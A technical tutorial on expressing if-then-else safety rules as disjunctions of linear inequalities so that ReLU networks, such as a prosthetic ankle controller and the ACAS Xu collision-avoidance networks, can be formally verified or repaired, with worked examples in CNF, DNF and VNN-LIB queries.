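# Writing if-then-else safety rules as disjunctions of linear inequalities to verify and repair neural networks

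## Conditional safety rules and the networks they govern

A conditional safety rule limits what a neural network may output for a given input, and takes the form "if P then Q" or "if P then Q, else R". Engineers write such rules for networks that control machines, because an output that is harmless in one situation can do damage in another. If they can express a rule as linear inequalities joined by "or", optimisation software can check whether a trained network obeys it, or change the network until it does.

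A robotic ankle controller is a small example. In *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023) trained a network to control a powered lower-leg prosthesis. Sensors on the thigh and shin measure each segment's angle and angular velocity 100 times a second. The network takes a window of ten readings, about forty numbers, and outputs one number, the target ankle angle. A conventional feedback controller then drives the motor towards that angle. For training data, the team recorded a healthy person walking without a prosthesis, so the network learned to imitate an ordinary gait.

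An ordinary gait may be wrong for a particular patient. A doctor or prosthetist may know that certain combinations of joint angles are harmful, for instance because they raise the risk of osteoarthritis, and want the device to avoid them. As an example of such a combination, Majd and colleagues chose thigh angles from -2 to -0.5 degrees together with ankle angles from 1 to 3 degrees. The rule in words:

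> If the thigh angle is between -2 and -0.5 degrees, the ankle angle must be at most 1 degree or at least 3 degrees.

At any other thigh angle the rule demands nothing. On a sheet of graph paper with the thigh angle running across and the ankle angle running up, the forbidden region is a box 1.5 degrees wide and 2 degrees high, and the rest of the sheet is allowed. (Strictly, the rule in words permits the top and bottom edges of the box, at exactly 3 and 1 degrees. That suits solvers, which work with "at most" and "at least" and have no use for "strictly less than".)

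The other running example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers trained neural networks to replace a table of scores that was too large for current avionics (*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2018). Each network takes five numbers about an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder (its distance, two angles and both aircraft's speeds). It outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The lowest score marks the best advisory.

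*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) lists ten rules for these networks. One concerns a head-on encounter: if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, clear of conflict must not have the lowest score. The rule applies at a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, a bearing within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, a nearly opposite heading (at least 3.10 radians), and speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. At those speeds the two aircraft are less than a second apart horizontally. Another rule applies to only one of the 45 networks, the one for encounters in which the previous advisory was weak left and the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for 100 seconds. For a certain range of inputs, either weak left or clear of conflict must have the lowest score. The head-on rule also contains an "or", though implicitly, because a score that is not the lowest must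 be higher than at least one of the other four.

### What a ReLU network computes

In a feedforward network, numbers pass through a series of layers in one direction. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. Both running examples use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The final layer usually outputs its weighted sums without applying an activation function.

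*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives about the smallest possible example, a network that computes max(0, 2x + 1). The weighted sum is 7 when x = 3, so the output is also 7, but when x = -2 the sum is -3 and the output is 0. The graph is flat up to x = -0.5 and then rises in a straight line. Bigger networks have many more bends and inputs, but they are still straight between the bends, which is why people call them piecewise linear. The ankle controller has three hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 32 ReLUs each, and every ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers.

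A ReLU is itself a small if-then-else rule: if z is at least 0, output z, else output 0. Software that analyzes a ReLU network must therefore handle disjunctions even when there is no safety rule, and it can use the same methods for the disjunctions in a safety rule.

### Linear inequalities and the programs built from them

A linear inequality compares a weighted sum of variables with a constant. For example, 2y1 - y2 ≤ 3 holds when y1 = 1 and y2 = 0, because the left side is 2, but fails when y1 = 3 and y2 = 1, because the left side is 5. On a graph, the points that satisfy a linear inequality in two variables all lie on one side of a straight line.

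A linear program minimises or maximises a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities that must all hold. Suppose the ankle network outputs 1.8 degrees when the thigh is at -1, and that, for the moment, only angles up to 1 degree are permitted. To find the permitted angle y nearest to 1.8, we minimise d subject to y ≤ 1, d ≥ y - 1.8 and d ≥ 1.8 - y. The last two inequalities ensure that d is at least the distance between y and 1.8, whether y is above or below 1.8. The solution is y = 1, with d = 0.8. Katz and colleagues describe the simplex method, the standard algorithm for such systems, as highly efficient.

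The actual rule also allows angles of 3 degrees or more, and a linear program cannot express that "or". Adding a binary variable b, which can only be 0 or 1, solves this by indicating which alternative the solver has chosen. If b = 0, y ≤ 1 must hold; if b = 1, y ≥ 3 must hold. The nearest allowed output is 0.8 degrees away with b = 0 and 1.2 degrees away with b = 1, so the solver returns b = 0 and y = 1. If the network had output 2.4 degrees, the distances would have been 1.4 and 0.6, and the solver would have returned b = 1 and y = 3.

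A problem of this kind is a mixed-integer linear program, or MILP. If the quantity to minimise is a squared distance, the problem is instead a mixed-integer quadratic program, or MIQP, which is what Majd and colleagues solve to repair their ankle controller. One binary variable gives only two cases to compare, but each additional one can double the number of cases.

### Why a list of limits cannot describe the rule

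The prosthesis also had a simpler requirement. In walking tests, Majd and colleagues kept the ankle angle between -14 and 24 degrees whatever the thigh was doing, partly to prevent the mechanism from being driven into its stops. On the graph, this range is a horizontal strip. The strip is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in it stays inside it. Any list of linear inequalities that must all hold describes a convex set, because each inequality keeps only the points on one side of a straight boundary.

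Restoring the forbidden box leaves a hole in the allowed region, so the region is not convex. With the thigh at -1, for example, ankle angles of 0.5 and 3.5 are both allowed, but their midpoint, 2, is inside the box. No list of linear inequalities joined by "and" can describe such a region. Averaging two safe commands for the same thigh angle always gives a safe command under a simple bound, but it may give an unsafe one under the conditional rule.

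The hole comes from the consequence, "at most 1 or at least 3". A condition alone can also make the allowed region non-convex. Suppose the rule were only "if the thigh angle is between -2 and -0.5, the ankle angle must be at most 1". The allowed region would have a notch cut into it from above, and a straight line between allowed points on either side of the notch could pass through forbidden values. But for any single thigh angle, the permitted ankle angles would form one unbroken range. Majd and colleagues repair their network at recorded inputs, where the thigh angle is known and the condition is therefore either true or false. The only "or" their rule leaves for the solver is whether the ankle angle should be at most 1 or at least 3.

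### Verifying, repairing and correcting

Suppose again that the thigh is at -1 and the network outputs 1.8 degrees, which is inside the box. Engineers might do three things about this, which are easy to confuse because all three start from the same rule.

Verification checks, without changing the network, whether any input in a given region leads to a forbidden output. It can end in a proof that none does, a counterexample such as the input just described, or a timeout. Katz and colleagues proved the head-on rule for all 42 ACAS Xu networks they applied it to, and found a counterexample to the weak-left rule. Developers of verification tools have compared them in a yearly competition since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that each specification there describes a counterexample, so a tool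 proves a property by showing that no such counterexample exists. The specifications may contain "or" on both the input side and the output side, which conditional rules need. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the regular benchmarks in 2025 still included the ACAS Xu networks, as well as explicit if-then rules for networks that estimate the remaining service life of an aircraft component.

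Repair changes the network's weights so that the output for a counterexample input moves out of the box, while the network otherwise stays close to its former behaviour. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that retraining changes a controller everywhere and may introduce new failures. Repair can have side effects as well, and its guarantee may be narrow. The guarantee that Majd and colleagues prove covers only the inputs they used in the repair.

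Run-time correction leaves the weights alone and intercepts the output. In the ankle example, a small program between the network and the motor would replace 1.8 with 1 whenever the situation came up. Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, do this for classifiers by adding a layer that checks the order of the scores against the rules and rearranges them if they break one. (They treat the highest ACAS Xu score as the best, the reverse of the convention in *Reluplex*, so their inequalities point the other way.) They argue that an alarm would not be enough for an unmanned aircraft, which cannot abort the computation in mid-flight, and they object to repair because it can reduce accuracy on inputs the rule doesn't cover. Kresse and colleagues object to blocking unsafe actions at run time because the action that caused the danger may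 have come many steps earlier, and it can be too late by the time the controller is about to do something visibly unsafe. Their example is a car that is already going too fast to stop.

### Where the approach came from

*Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (Majd, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) began the line of work behind the ankle example. It formulates repair as an MIQP that changes the weights of a single layer so that the network satisfies the rule at a set of sample inputs, while keeping its error on the original task as small as possible. The MIQP already used binary variables to record whether each ReLU was on or off, but the rule had to consist of linear equalities and inequalities that all hold at once.

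In one of their own experiments, they wanted the ACAS Xu network from the weak-left rule to give its lowest score to clear of conflict or weak left. Because they could not write "or", they required both scores to be lower than the other three, which is stricter. If clear of conflict scores 1, weak right 3, weak left 5 and the two strong turns 6 and 7, the network's advice is acceptable, but the scores break the stricter rule because weak left scores higher than weak right. The substitution did little harm in that experiment, where very small changes to the last layer's weights were enough. It would do more harm for the ankle, because somebody would have to pick a side of the box in advance and, at those thigh angles, forbid every ankle angle on the other side, however natural it was for the wearer.

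The prosthesis paper removed the restriction. It accepted rules written as disjunctions, meaning linear inequalities in the network's inputs and outputs joined by "or", at least one of which must hold. It treated if-then-else rules as a separate class from simple bounds and limits on how fast the command may change. The method still repaired one layer at a time, needed piecewise linear activation functions, and could only constrain the network's output directly. In *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024), Majd, Clark and colleagues set out to remove those limitations so that they could also constrain quantities a separate model predicts, such as the pressure on the wearer's foot. To do so, they dropped the mixed-integer program and returned to gradient descent, with penalties for breaking the constraints.

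## Writing an if-then-else rule as linear inequalities joined by "or"

The rule "if P then Q" fails only when P is true and Q is false. Otherwise P is false or Q is true, so the rule means the same as "(not P) or Q". For example, when the thigh is at 10 degrees, the condition of the ankle rule is false, so the rule is true for any ankle angle. When the thigh is at -1 degrees, the condition is true, so the rule is true only if Q is true.

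An "else" adds a requirement for when P is false. "If P then Q, else R" becomes "((not P) or Q) and (P or R)". When P is true, the second bracket is already satisfied, so Q must hold. When P is false, the first bracket is already satisfied, so R must hold.

### From brackets to clauses

The next step is to remove each "not". By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)", and "not (A or B)" is the same as "(not A) and (not B)". Applying these laws repeatedly moves each "not" inward until it stands in front of a single inequality, which we then reverse. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes software that does this automatically. In its example, the negation of "x ≥ 7 and y < 3" is "x < 7 or y ≥ 3". Reversing an inequality also changes its strictness, so "at least" becomes "strictly less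 than", and vice versa.

In the ankle rule, P is "thigh ≥ -2 and thigh ≤ -0.5", so "not P" is "thigh < -2 or thigh > -0.5". Q is already two inequalities joined by "or". The whole rule is therefore:

> thigh < -2, or thigh > -0.5, or ankle ≤ 1, or ankle ≥ 3.

This is a single clause (a disjunction of linear inequalities). If the thigh is at -1 and the ankle at 1.8, all four inequalities are false and the network breaks the rule. Moving the ankle to 0.9 would make the third inequality true, and moving the thigh to 4 would make the second true. The repair method of Majd and colleagues accepts rules in exactly this form, with any number of disjuncts.

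Most rules with an "else" need more than one clause. We separate the clauses by rewriting "A or (B and C)" as "(A or B) and (A or C)", which is equivalent. The result is a list of clauses that must all hold, called conjunctive normal form (CNF).

Suppose P, Q and R each consist of inequalities joined by "and", with k in P, m in Q and r in R. Negating P gives k inequalities joined by "or", and each inequality in Q must hold unless one of those k does, so "(not P) or Q" becomes m clauses of k + 1 inequalities each. If any inequality in P fails, all of R must hold, so "P or R" becomes k × r clauses, each containing one inequality from P and one from R.

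Consider a simplified ankle rule with an "else": if the thigh is between -2 and -0.5, the ankle must be between -14 and 1, else it must be between -14 and 24. Here k, m and r are all 2, so we should get two clauses of three inequalities and four clauses of two:

1. thigh < -2, or thigh > -0.5, or ankle ≥ -14
2. thigh < -2, or thigh > -0.5, or ankle ≤ 1
3. thigh ≥ -2, or ankle ≥ -14
4. thigh ≥ -2, or ankle ≤ 24
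5. thigh ≤ -0.5, or ankle ≥ -14
6. thigh ≤ -0.5, or ankle ≤ 24

The mechanical translation is correct but longer than necessary. The ankle must be at least -14 in both branches, so clauses 1, 3 and 5 reduce to the bound "ankle ≥ -14". It must also be at most 24 in both branches, so clauses 4 and 6 reduce to "ankle ≤ 24", and only clause 2 is still conditional.

### Clauses or alternatives

The same rule can also be written in disjunctive normal form (DNF), as a list of alternatives, each a set of linear inequalities that must all hold. "If P then Q, else R" is true if P and Q both hold, or if P fails and R holds. The first case gives one alternative, and each of the k ways P can fail gives another, for k + 1 in total. For the simplified ankle rule, the alternatives are three side-by-side rectangles on the graph: one for thigh angles below -2, one for angles from -2 to -0.5 (with a lower ceiling),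 and one for angles above -0.5.

The number of alternatives grows faster than the number of clauses as rules are added, even though this one rule needs only three alternatives and six clauses. Clauses for different rules go into one longer list, but the numbers of alternatives have to be multiplied, because every alternative for one rule may combine with every alternative for another. Leino and colleagues use DNF in the layer that corrects a classifier's output, and the worst-case computation in their method grows with this product. Ten rules with four alternatives each would give 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations. To reduce this work, their software considers only the rules whose conditions hold at the current input, and generates the combinations one at a time until it finds one that works.

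The number of CNF clauses can also multiply when a rule's consequence has several alternatives, each made up of several inequalities. For example, the ACAS Xu weak-left rule involves five scores, y0 (clear of conflict), y1 (weak left), y2 (weak right), y3 (strong left) and y4 (strong right). Either y0 must be the lowest, which takes four inequalities, or y1 must be, which takes another four. Distributing "or" over "and" without simplifying gives 4 × 4 = 16 clauses of two inequalities each, before we add the condition on the inputs.

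Three are enough:

- y0 ≤ y2, or y1 ≤ y2
- y0 ≤ y3, or y1 ≤ y3
- y0 ≤ y4, or y1 ≤ y4

If these hold, none of the other three advisories scores lower than both "clear of conflict" and "weak left", so the lower of those two has the lowest score overall. Adding the condition lengthens each clause by one disjunct for every inequality in the condition. Looking for this kind of shortcut by hand is worthwhile because a solver has to process every clause it receives.

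### An ACAS Xu rule, and which score is best

The second of the ten ACAS Xu rules, φ2, covers an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft. It applies to the networks for which the previous advisory was anything except clear of conflict. As Leino and colleagues write it, the condition is a distance ρ of at least 55,947.691 feet, an own speed of at least 1,145 feet per second and an intruder speed of at most 60. The consequence is that clear of conflict must not have the lowest score. As in the head-on rule, that takes four inequalities joined by "or". With the three negated inequalities from the condition, the rule is one clause of seven:

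> ρ < 55,947.691, or own speed < 1,145, or intruder speed > 60, or y1 < y0, or y2 < y0, or y3 < y0, or y4 < y0.

In their example of a violation, a network outputs the scores 100, 900, 300, 140 and 500, and the second advisory, with 900, is the right one. The network has chosen correctly but still breaks the rule, because clear of conflict has the lowest score.

Leino and colleagues reverse the original scoring. In the original networks, the lowest score is best, so the rule is that clear of conflict must not have the *highest* score, and the last four inequalities become y0 < y1, y0 < y2, y0 < y3 and y0 < y4. The same five numbers satisfy these inequalities, since 100 is less than 900. Anyone who copies the inequalities from one paper and the network from another will verify the wrong rule, and the software's output will not show the mistake.

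Both conventions are in use. For the head-on rule, the tutorial for Vehicle, a language for writing network specifications, requires that the score for clear of conflict "will not be minimal", while Leino and colleagues require that it not be maximal. MathWorks multiplies the networks' outputs by -1 in its ACAS Xu example, so it has to change one of the verifier's settings from "max" to "min". A user can check which convention a network follows by running it on an encounter with an obvious answer, such as a slow intruder that is far away and flying off, and seeing whether clear of conflict gets the highest or lowest score.

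### Describing a counterexample

To describe a counterexample for a verification tool, we negate the rule: "not ((not P) or Q)" is "P and (not Q)". For the ankle this gives:

> thigh ≥ -2, and thigh ≤ -0.5, and ankle > 1, and ankle < 3.

The requirement was four inequalities joined by "or", and its negation is four inequalities joined by "and". On the graph they describe the forbidden box, which is convex even though the allowed region around it is not. For φ2, in the version of Leino and colleagues, a counterexample is an input that meets the condition and for which y0 ≤ y1, y0 ≤ y2, y0 ≤ y3 and y0 ≤ y4. (Leino and colleagues would write "<" here. They assume that no two scores are ever equal, which lets them negate a comparison by swapping its sides.)

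A network fails a list of requirements if it breaks any one clause, so the counterexample is a disjunction with one alternative per clause. The six clauses of the simplified ankle rule become six alternatives. The three clauses of the weak-left rule become three, in which "weak right", "strong left" or "strong right", respectively, scores lower than both "clear of conflict" and "weak left". Negating a requirement in CNF gives a counterexample directly in DNF, so the number of alternatives doesn't multiply in this step.

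This fits the specifications in the yearly verification competition, which Ladner and colleagues describe as disjunctions over conjunctions. The most common kind there, the robustness rule, shows the same reversal. It requires an image classifier to give the same answer for every small change to a picture, so the correct class must outscore every other class. The query is a search for a changed picture on which wrong class 1 wins, or wrong class 2 wins, and so on.

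Some tools do the whole translation. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) presents a program that lets users write the implication directly, then reduces it to an equivalent set of problems in a form the chosen verifier accepts. In one example, the condition concerns the output: if the network classifies a picture as a coat, the score for "pullover" must not be lower than the score for "sneaker". The rule is negated as before, so a counterexample is a picture for which "coat" has the highest score and "pullover" scores lower than "sneaker". When a verifier reports a counterexample, DNNV runs the network on it to confirm that it breaks the rule. The same check is sensible for a hand-written translation.

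### The ankle query in VNN-LIB

VNN-LIB is the standard language for such queries. The ankle network takes ten readings of four numbers each. Suppose it receives them in order of time, with the thigh angle first in each reading. Counting from 0, the latest thigh angle is then input 36. Apart from an opening line that gives the version of the language, the core of the query is:

```
(declare-network ankle_controller
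  (declare-input X real [40])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

; the condition holds
(assert (and (>= X[36] -2.0) (<= X[36] -0.5)))

; the consequence fails
(assert (and (> Y[0] 1.0) (< Y[0] 3.0)))
```

The operator comes before the things it compares, so `(> Y[0] 1.0)` means that the ankle angle is greater than 1. The network is in a separate file, usually in the ONNX format. If the verifier returns "unsatisfiable", no input makes both assertions true, and the network satisfies the rule. If it returns "satisfiable", it also returns forty input values for which the network outputs a forbidden angle. A practical query would also bound the other 39 inputs. Otherwise the verifier might return a combination of leg angles and velocities that no human leg could produce.

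Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the current version in December 2025, and Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out its foundations in May 2026. They list several faults in version 1.0:

- **Syntax.** Version 1.0 had no precise grammar, so the developers of different verifiers implemented variants that were incompatible with one another. It also relied on a naming habit, in which variables starting with X were inputs and those starting with Y were outputs. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and declares inputs and outputs explicitly. It can also describe queries about several networks at once.
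- **Types.** Computers run networks in finite-precision arithmetic, which rounds after each step, but many verifiers reason as if the numbers were exact. Version 1.0 gave users no way to state which they wanted. In version 2.0, `float32` means the rounded numbers the computer actually uses, while `real` gives the verifier permission to treat them as exact, and accepts that its answer may be wrong because of rounding.
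- **Meaning.** Version 1.0 never defined which mathematical problem a query represented. Version 2.0 does: given the networks, is there an input for which every assertion is true? Roy and colleagues also formalised the standard in Agda, a program for checking proofs, to make sure that its definitions are consistent.

Adoption has been quick. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 competition came with a version 2.0 specification, although some tools used version 1.0 instead when a specification contained a construct they didn't support.

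The language has "and", "or" and six comparisons, but no "not" or "if", so whoever writes a query must translate the rule by hand or with a tool such as DNNV or Vehicle. A query can refer only to the network's inputs, its outputs and, in version 2.0, values in its hidden layers, and these may not be in degrees. If the engineers subtracted 10 from every thigh angle and divided the result by 20 before training, whoever writes the query must convert the bounds -2 and -0.5 to -0.6 and -0.525. Daggitt and colleagues built their compiler partly to do such conversions automatically, so that users can write rules in the original units.

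### Strict inequalities and margins

Negating "at least" gives "strictly less than", which solvers for linear and mixed-integer programs cannot handle. The usual fix is to allow equality or add a small margin ε, and which one is safe depends on the purpose.

For a proof, the description of a counterexample should be slightly too broad. If we replace "ankle > 1" with "ankle ≥ 1" and the verifier still finds no counterexample, the rule holds. It may raise a false alarm at exactly 1 degree, which the rule permits. If we instead write "ankle ≥ 1.01", every counterexample it finds is a real violation, but it would miss an output of 1.005.

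For a repair, the requirement should be slightly stricter than the safety rule. Requiring an ankle angle of at most 0.99 or at least 3.01 leaves room for rounding errors when the prosthesis runs the network. The margin must also be larger than the solver's tolerance, because solvers accept solutions that violate a constraint by a tiny amount.

Tolerances can change the answer to a query. In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small fixed amount. Suppose a network's highest output in some region is 0.99995 and the query asks for an output of at least 1. No counterexample exists, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, the input that produces 0.99995 is accepted as one. Ladner and colleagues point out that two tools could then give contradictory answers and both count as correct. The 2026 rules required the input to meet the specification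 exactly. A counterexample whose output missed by up to 0.0001 still earned full points, but it no longer counted as evidence against a tool that had proved the property.

Margins need extra care in a rule with an "else". If we relax "thigh < -2" to "thigh ≤ -2", a thigh angle of exactly -2 satisfies both P and the relaxed "not P", so neither Q nor R applies there. If we tighten it to "thigh ≤ -2.01", angles between -2.01 and -2 satisfy neither condition, and the network must satisfy both Q and R. This is harmless when Q is "at most 1" and R is "at most 24", but if Q and R contradict each other, no output is allowed at those angles.

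### Rules that pass for the wrong reason

It is easy to reverse an implication by mistake. "If the ankle angle is at most 1 or at least 3, the thigh must be between -2 and -0.5" uses the same inequalities as the ankle rule, but it permits everything inside the forbidden box and rules out most of an ordinary stride. Swapping the two parts is safe if both are also negated, as in "if the ankle is between 1 and 3, the thigh must be outside the range", which gives the same clause as the original except at the edges of the box. Testing a few points by hand can reveal a reversed rule. For example, the original rule forbids a thigh angle of -1 with an ankle angle of 1.8, but the reversed rule permits it.

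Another mistake is to put the requirement into the query without negating it. *TorchVNNLIB*, an online introduction to software that loads VNN-LIB files, shows a file with the assertion `(>= Y_0 Y_1)` and describes it as requiring the first output to be at least as large as the second for all inputs in a box. Under the competition's convention, a verifier would instead search for an input where the first output is at least as large as the second and report it as a counterexample, so it would count the desired behaviour as a failure.

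A rule can also pass because its condition is never true. If someone swaps the bounds and writes "thigh ≥ -0.5 and thigh ≤ -2", no thigh angle qualifies, and every network obeys the rule. Similarly, if designers rescale a network's input speeds to lie between -0.5 and 0.5 but forget to rescale the condition "own speed ≥ 1,145", it is always false. In both cases the verifier quickly and correctly returns "unsatisfiable", which looks like a proof of safety. To catch this, we can delete the assertions about the output and run the query again. If the verifier doesn't easily find an input this time, the condition is at fault.

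### Rules that contradict each other

Two reasonable rules can leave no permitted output where their conditions overlap. Suppose a second prosthetist adds that the ankle must be between 1.5 and 2.5 degrees whenever the thigh is between -1 and 0. Both rules apply for thigh angles from -1 to -0.5, where the old rule forbids every ankle angle that the new one allows, so any network will break at least one of them. A repair program that includes such a thigh angle will have no solution, and engineers may blame the network for being too inflexible.

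If the consequences mention only outputs, we can find such a clash without the network. Two rules contradict each other if some input meets both conditions and no output meets both consequences, and a solver can check these two things separately. The conditions may overlap at only a single point. In an example from Leino and colleagues, one rule requires y0 < y1 when x ≤ 0.5 and another requires y1 < y0 when x ≥ 0.5. At x = 0.5 no scores satisfy both, and their correcting layer returns no answer. Making one of the inequalities in the conditions strict would remove the conflict.

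Checking the rules in pairs can miss a contradiction. Any two of the requirements y0 < y1, y1 < y2 and y2 < y0 are compatible, but all three together are impossible. For rules about the order of scores, Leino and colleagues draw an arrow from each score that must be higher to the one that must be lower. The rules are consistent exactly when the arrows don't form a loop.

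## Which requirements fit this form and which do not

Every rule so far uses "and", "or" and "not" to combine linear inequalities in the network's inputs and outputs. The points that such a rule allows form a finite union of polyhedra. A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities, and it may be unbounded. The ankle rule allows a union of four overlapping half-planes, one for each disjunct, which together cover everything except the box. Conversely, we can write any finite union of polyhedra in DNF, with one alternative for each polyhedron. A requirement therefore fits if the boundary between allowed and forbidden points consists of finitely many flat pieces.

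*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verification can be exact if the network is also piecewise linear. In practice, tools often compute bounds instead, which may contain approximation errors.

Limits on an output fit this form easily. Majd and colleagues trained a network to predict the position of the tip of a six-jointed robot arm, then repaired it to keep one coordinate at or below 0.5, because a human worker might occupy the space beyond. This limit is a single linear inequality. Rankings of scores and forbidden boxes also fit, as in the ACAS Xu and ankle rules.

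Absolute values also fit. A rate limit such as |a - b| ≤ 5 means "a - b ≤ 5 and b - a ≤ 5", while |y - 2| ≥ 1 means "y ≤ 1 or y ≥ 3", which is the consequence of the ankle rule. In another experiment, the same team confined a network's two outputs to the region |y1 - 2.5| + |y2 - 2.5| ≤ 1.77. This region is a diamond, so it takes four linear inequalities, one for each combination of signs. With straight-line distance, the region would have been a circle, which no finite list of linear inequalities can describe exactly.

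Limits on products of outputs don't fit either. Suppose a network sets a motor's torque and speed, and their product, the power, must be at most 100. The boundary is a curve through (5, 20), (10, 10) and (20, 5).

Whether a requirement on a classifier's confidence fits this form can depend on the number of classes. Many classifiers turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. If y0, y1 and y2 are the scores, then with two classes, "at least 90% confident in class 0" means y0 - y1 ≥ ln 9 (about 2.2), which is linear. With three classes, it means e^(y1 - y0) + e^(y2 - y0) ≤ 1/9, which has a curved boundary.

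The requirement "The ankle angle must be safe on 99% of steps" does not fit this form for a different reason. No single input can violate it, so it does not describe a set of allowed points. Checking it also requires knowing how often each input occurs.

In "if a pedestrian is visible, brake", the consequence is linear, but nobody can write the condition as a list of inequalities on pixels. One workaround is to put an image generator in front of the network. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a generator turns five numbers into a camera image of a vehicle. One number is the distance to the vehicle, and the other four control the surroundings. Another network estimates the distance from the image. Together, the two form a single network with five inputs, and the condition becomes a range for each input. However, a proof covers only the images the generator can produce.

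### Known inputs and unknown inputs

The limits are looser for repair than for verification. Majd and colleagues repair a network at recorded inputs, so anything we can compute from the input is just a number by the time the solver sees it. The general form is

> a(x) · y ≤ b(x),

where x is the input, y is the output, and a and b may be any functions we can compute. They may involve squares, sines or a table lookup. The condition can be anything that has a definite answer for each recorded input. For the pedestrian rule, a person could label the images, and the repair program would add the braking constraint only for those that show a pedestrian. But y is still unknown, so the constraint must be linear in y, and a limit on the product of two outputs remains out of reach. A condition that mentions the output must also be linear in y, and it has to stay in the clause, because its truth may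 change during the repair.

In verification over a region, the solver has to cover every input at once, so x is also a variable and a(x) · y is a product of two unknowns.

### A speed limit near a round obstacle

A mobile robot from the 2021 repair paper shows the difference. The robot's network takes its position (px, py) and heading θ, and outputs a forward speed v and a turning speed ω. Majd and colleagues had trained the network to imitate a controller that drove the robot to a goal at (0, 0). They then added a circular obstacle of radius 0.2, centred on (-1.5, -3), that the robot had to avoid.

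They used a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive where the robot is safe and negative where it isn't. Here h is the squared distance from the obstacle's centre minus the squared radius:

> h = (px + 1.5)² + (py + 3)² - 0.04.

The rule is that h may not fall faster than γh per second, where γ is a constant that the engineer chooses. Far from the obstacle h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge h is 0 and may not fall at all, so a robot that starts outside and always obeys the rule never enters. Since the robot moves at speed v in direction θ, the rule becomes

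> 2[(px + 1.5) cos θ + (py + 3) sin θ] v + γh ≥ 0.

The turning speed doesn't appear, because turning on the spot leaves the distance unchanged.

Suppose γ = 1 and the robot is at (-2.5, -3), one unit from the centre and heading straight for it (θ = 0). Then h = 0.96 and the bracket is -1, so the rule is -2v + 0.96 ≥ 0, or v ≤ 0.48. At (-1.8, -3), 0.3 from the centre, h = 0.05 and the rule becomes v ≤ 0.083. If the robot turns round there, the coefficient of v becomes positive and any forward speed is allowed. The formula contains squares, a sine and a cosine, but at each recorded state it reduces to one linear inequality in v.

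Majd and colleagues added a similar constraint to keep the robot moving towards its goal, and let the solver relax it where the two conflicted. They repaired the last layer using 100 trajectories. After the repair, the simulated robot avoided the obstacle and slowed down near it. The repair changed weights by up to 2.45, compared with at most about 0.001 in their ACAS Xu experiment.

Verifying the same rule over a region means checking whether any state in it makes the left side negative. px, py and θ then vary, and v depends on them through the network. The formula multiplies v by (px + 1.5) and by cos θ, so a solver for linear constraints cannot handle it. Even the condition that the robot is outside the obstacle is no longer linear.

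### Replacing curves with straight lines

One remedy is to replace the rule with a stricter linear approximation. Suppose the robot always heads straight for the obstacle, at a distance d between 0.3 and 1 from its centre. With γ = 1, the speed limit is v ≤ d/2 - 0.02/d, which is slightly curved. Joining the curve's endpoints with a straight line gives the limit v ≤ 0.567d - 0.087. The line lies below the curve, so any speed it allows is safe, and it is never more than 0.014 too strict. If a verifier proves the linear rule, the original holds too, but a counterexample to the linear rule may still satisfy the original. Adding more lines would reduce the error but require more inequalities. Letting the position and heading vary freely would require far more inequalities, because we would need to approximate a surface in several dimensions.

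A polygon can approximate a round obstacle in the same way, if the network outputs a position directly. The smallest square around a circle forbids 27% more area than the circle. A regular octagon forbids about 5% more, but needs eight disjuncts instead of four.

A verifier can sometimes prove the error margin itself. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark based on a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The benchmark's proposers had approximated the network with linear models, one for each region. For each region, the verifier checks whether the network's output always stays within a given margin of the linear model. This requirement fits the form because its inequalities are linear in the inputs and outputs together.

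One can also train a small ReLU network to imitate the nonlinear part of a problem. Another benchmark in the competition does this for the motion of a quadrotor drone, so a verifier has to handle only ReLUs. But the proof then covers only the imitation, and it doesn't apply to the real drone unless somebody bounds the difference between the imitation and the drone's actual motion.

### Verifiers that accept nonlinear terms

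Some verifiers do the approximation themselves. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use one of them, α,β-CROWN, for problems of this kind. α,β-CROWN, which won both tracks of the 2026 competition, breaks a formula into elementary operations, such as additions, products, sines and ReLUs, and puts linear upper and lower bounds on each nonlinear one.

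For example, if x is between 1 and 2 and v is between 0 and 1, the product xv is at least v and x + 2v - 2, and at most 2v and x + v - 1. At x = 1.5 and v = 0.5, these bounds place the product between 0.5 and 1, and its true value is 0.75. Halving both ranges reduces the largest error from 0.25 to 0.0625. When the bounds are too loose to give an answer, the tool splits the region into smaller pieces and tries again. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which applies such bounds to systems with a network in a feedback loop, notes that they are exact for linear layers and valid but inexact for nonlinear operations.

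A conditional rule still becomes a disjunction, but the disjuncts may be nonlinear. For every state in a box, the robot's rule requires that h < 0 or that the barrier inequality holds. The tool bounds both disjuncts at once and discards any piece of the box where one of them holds for every state.

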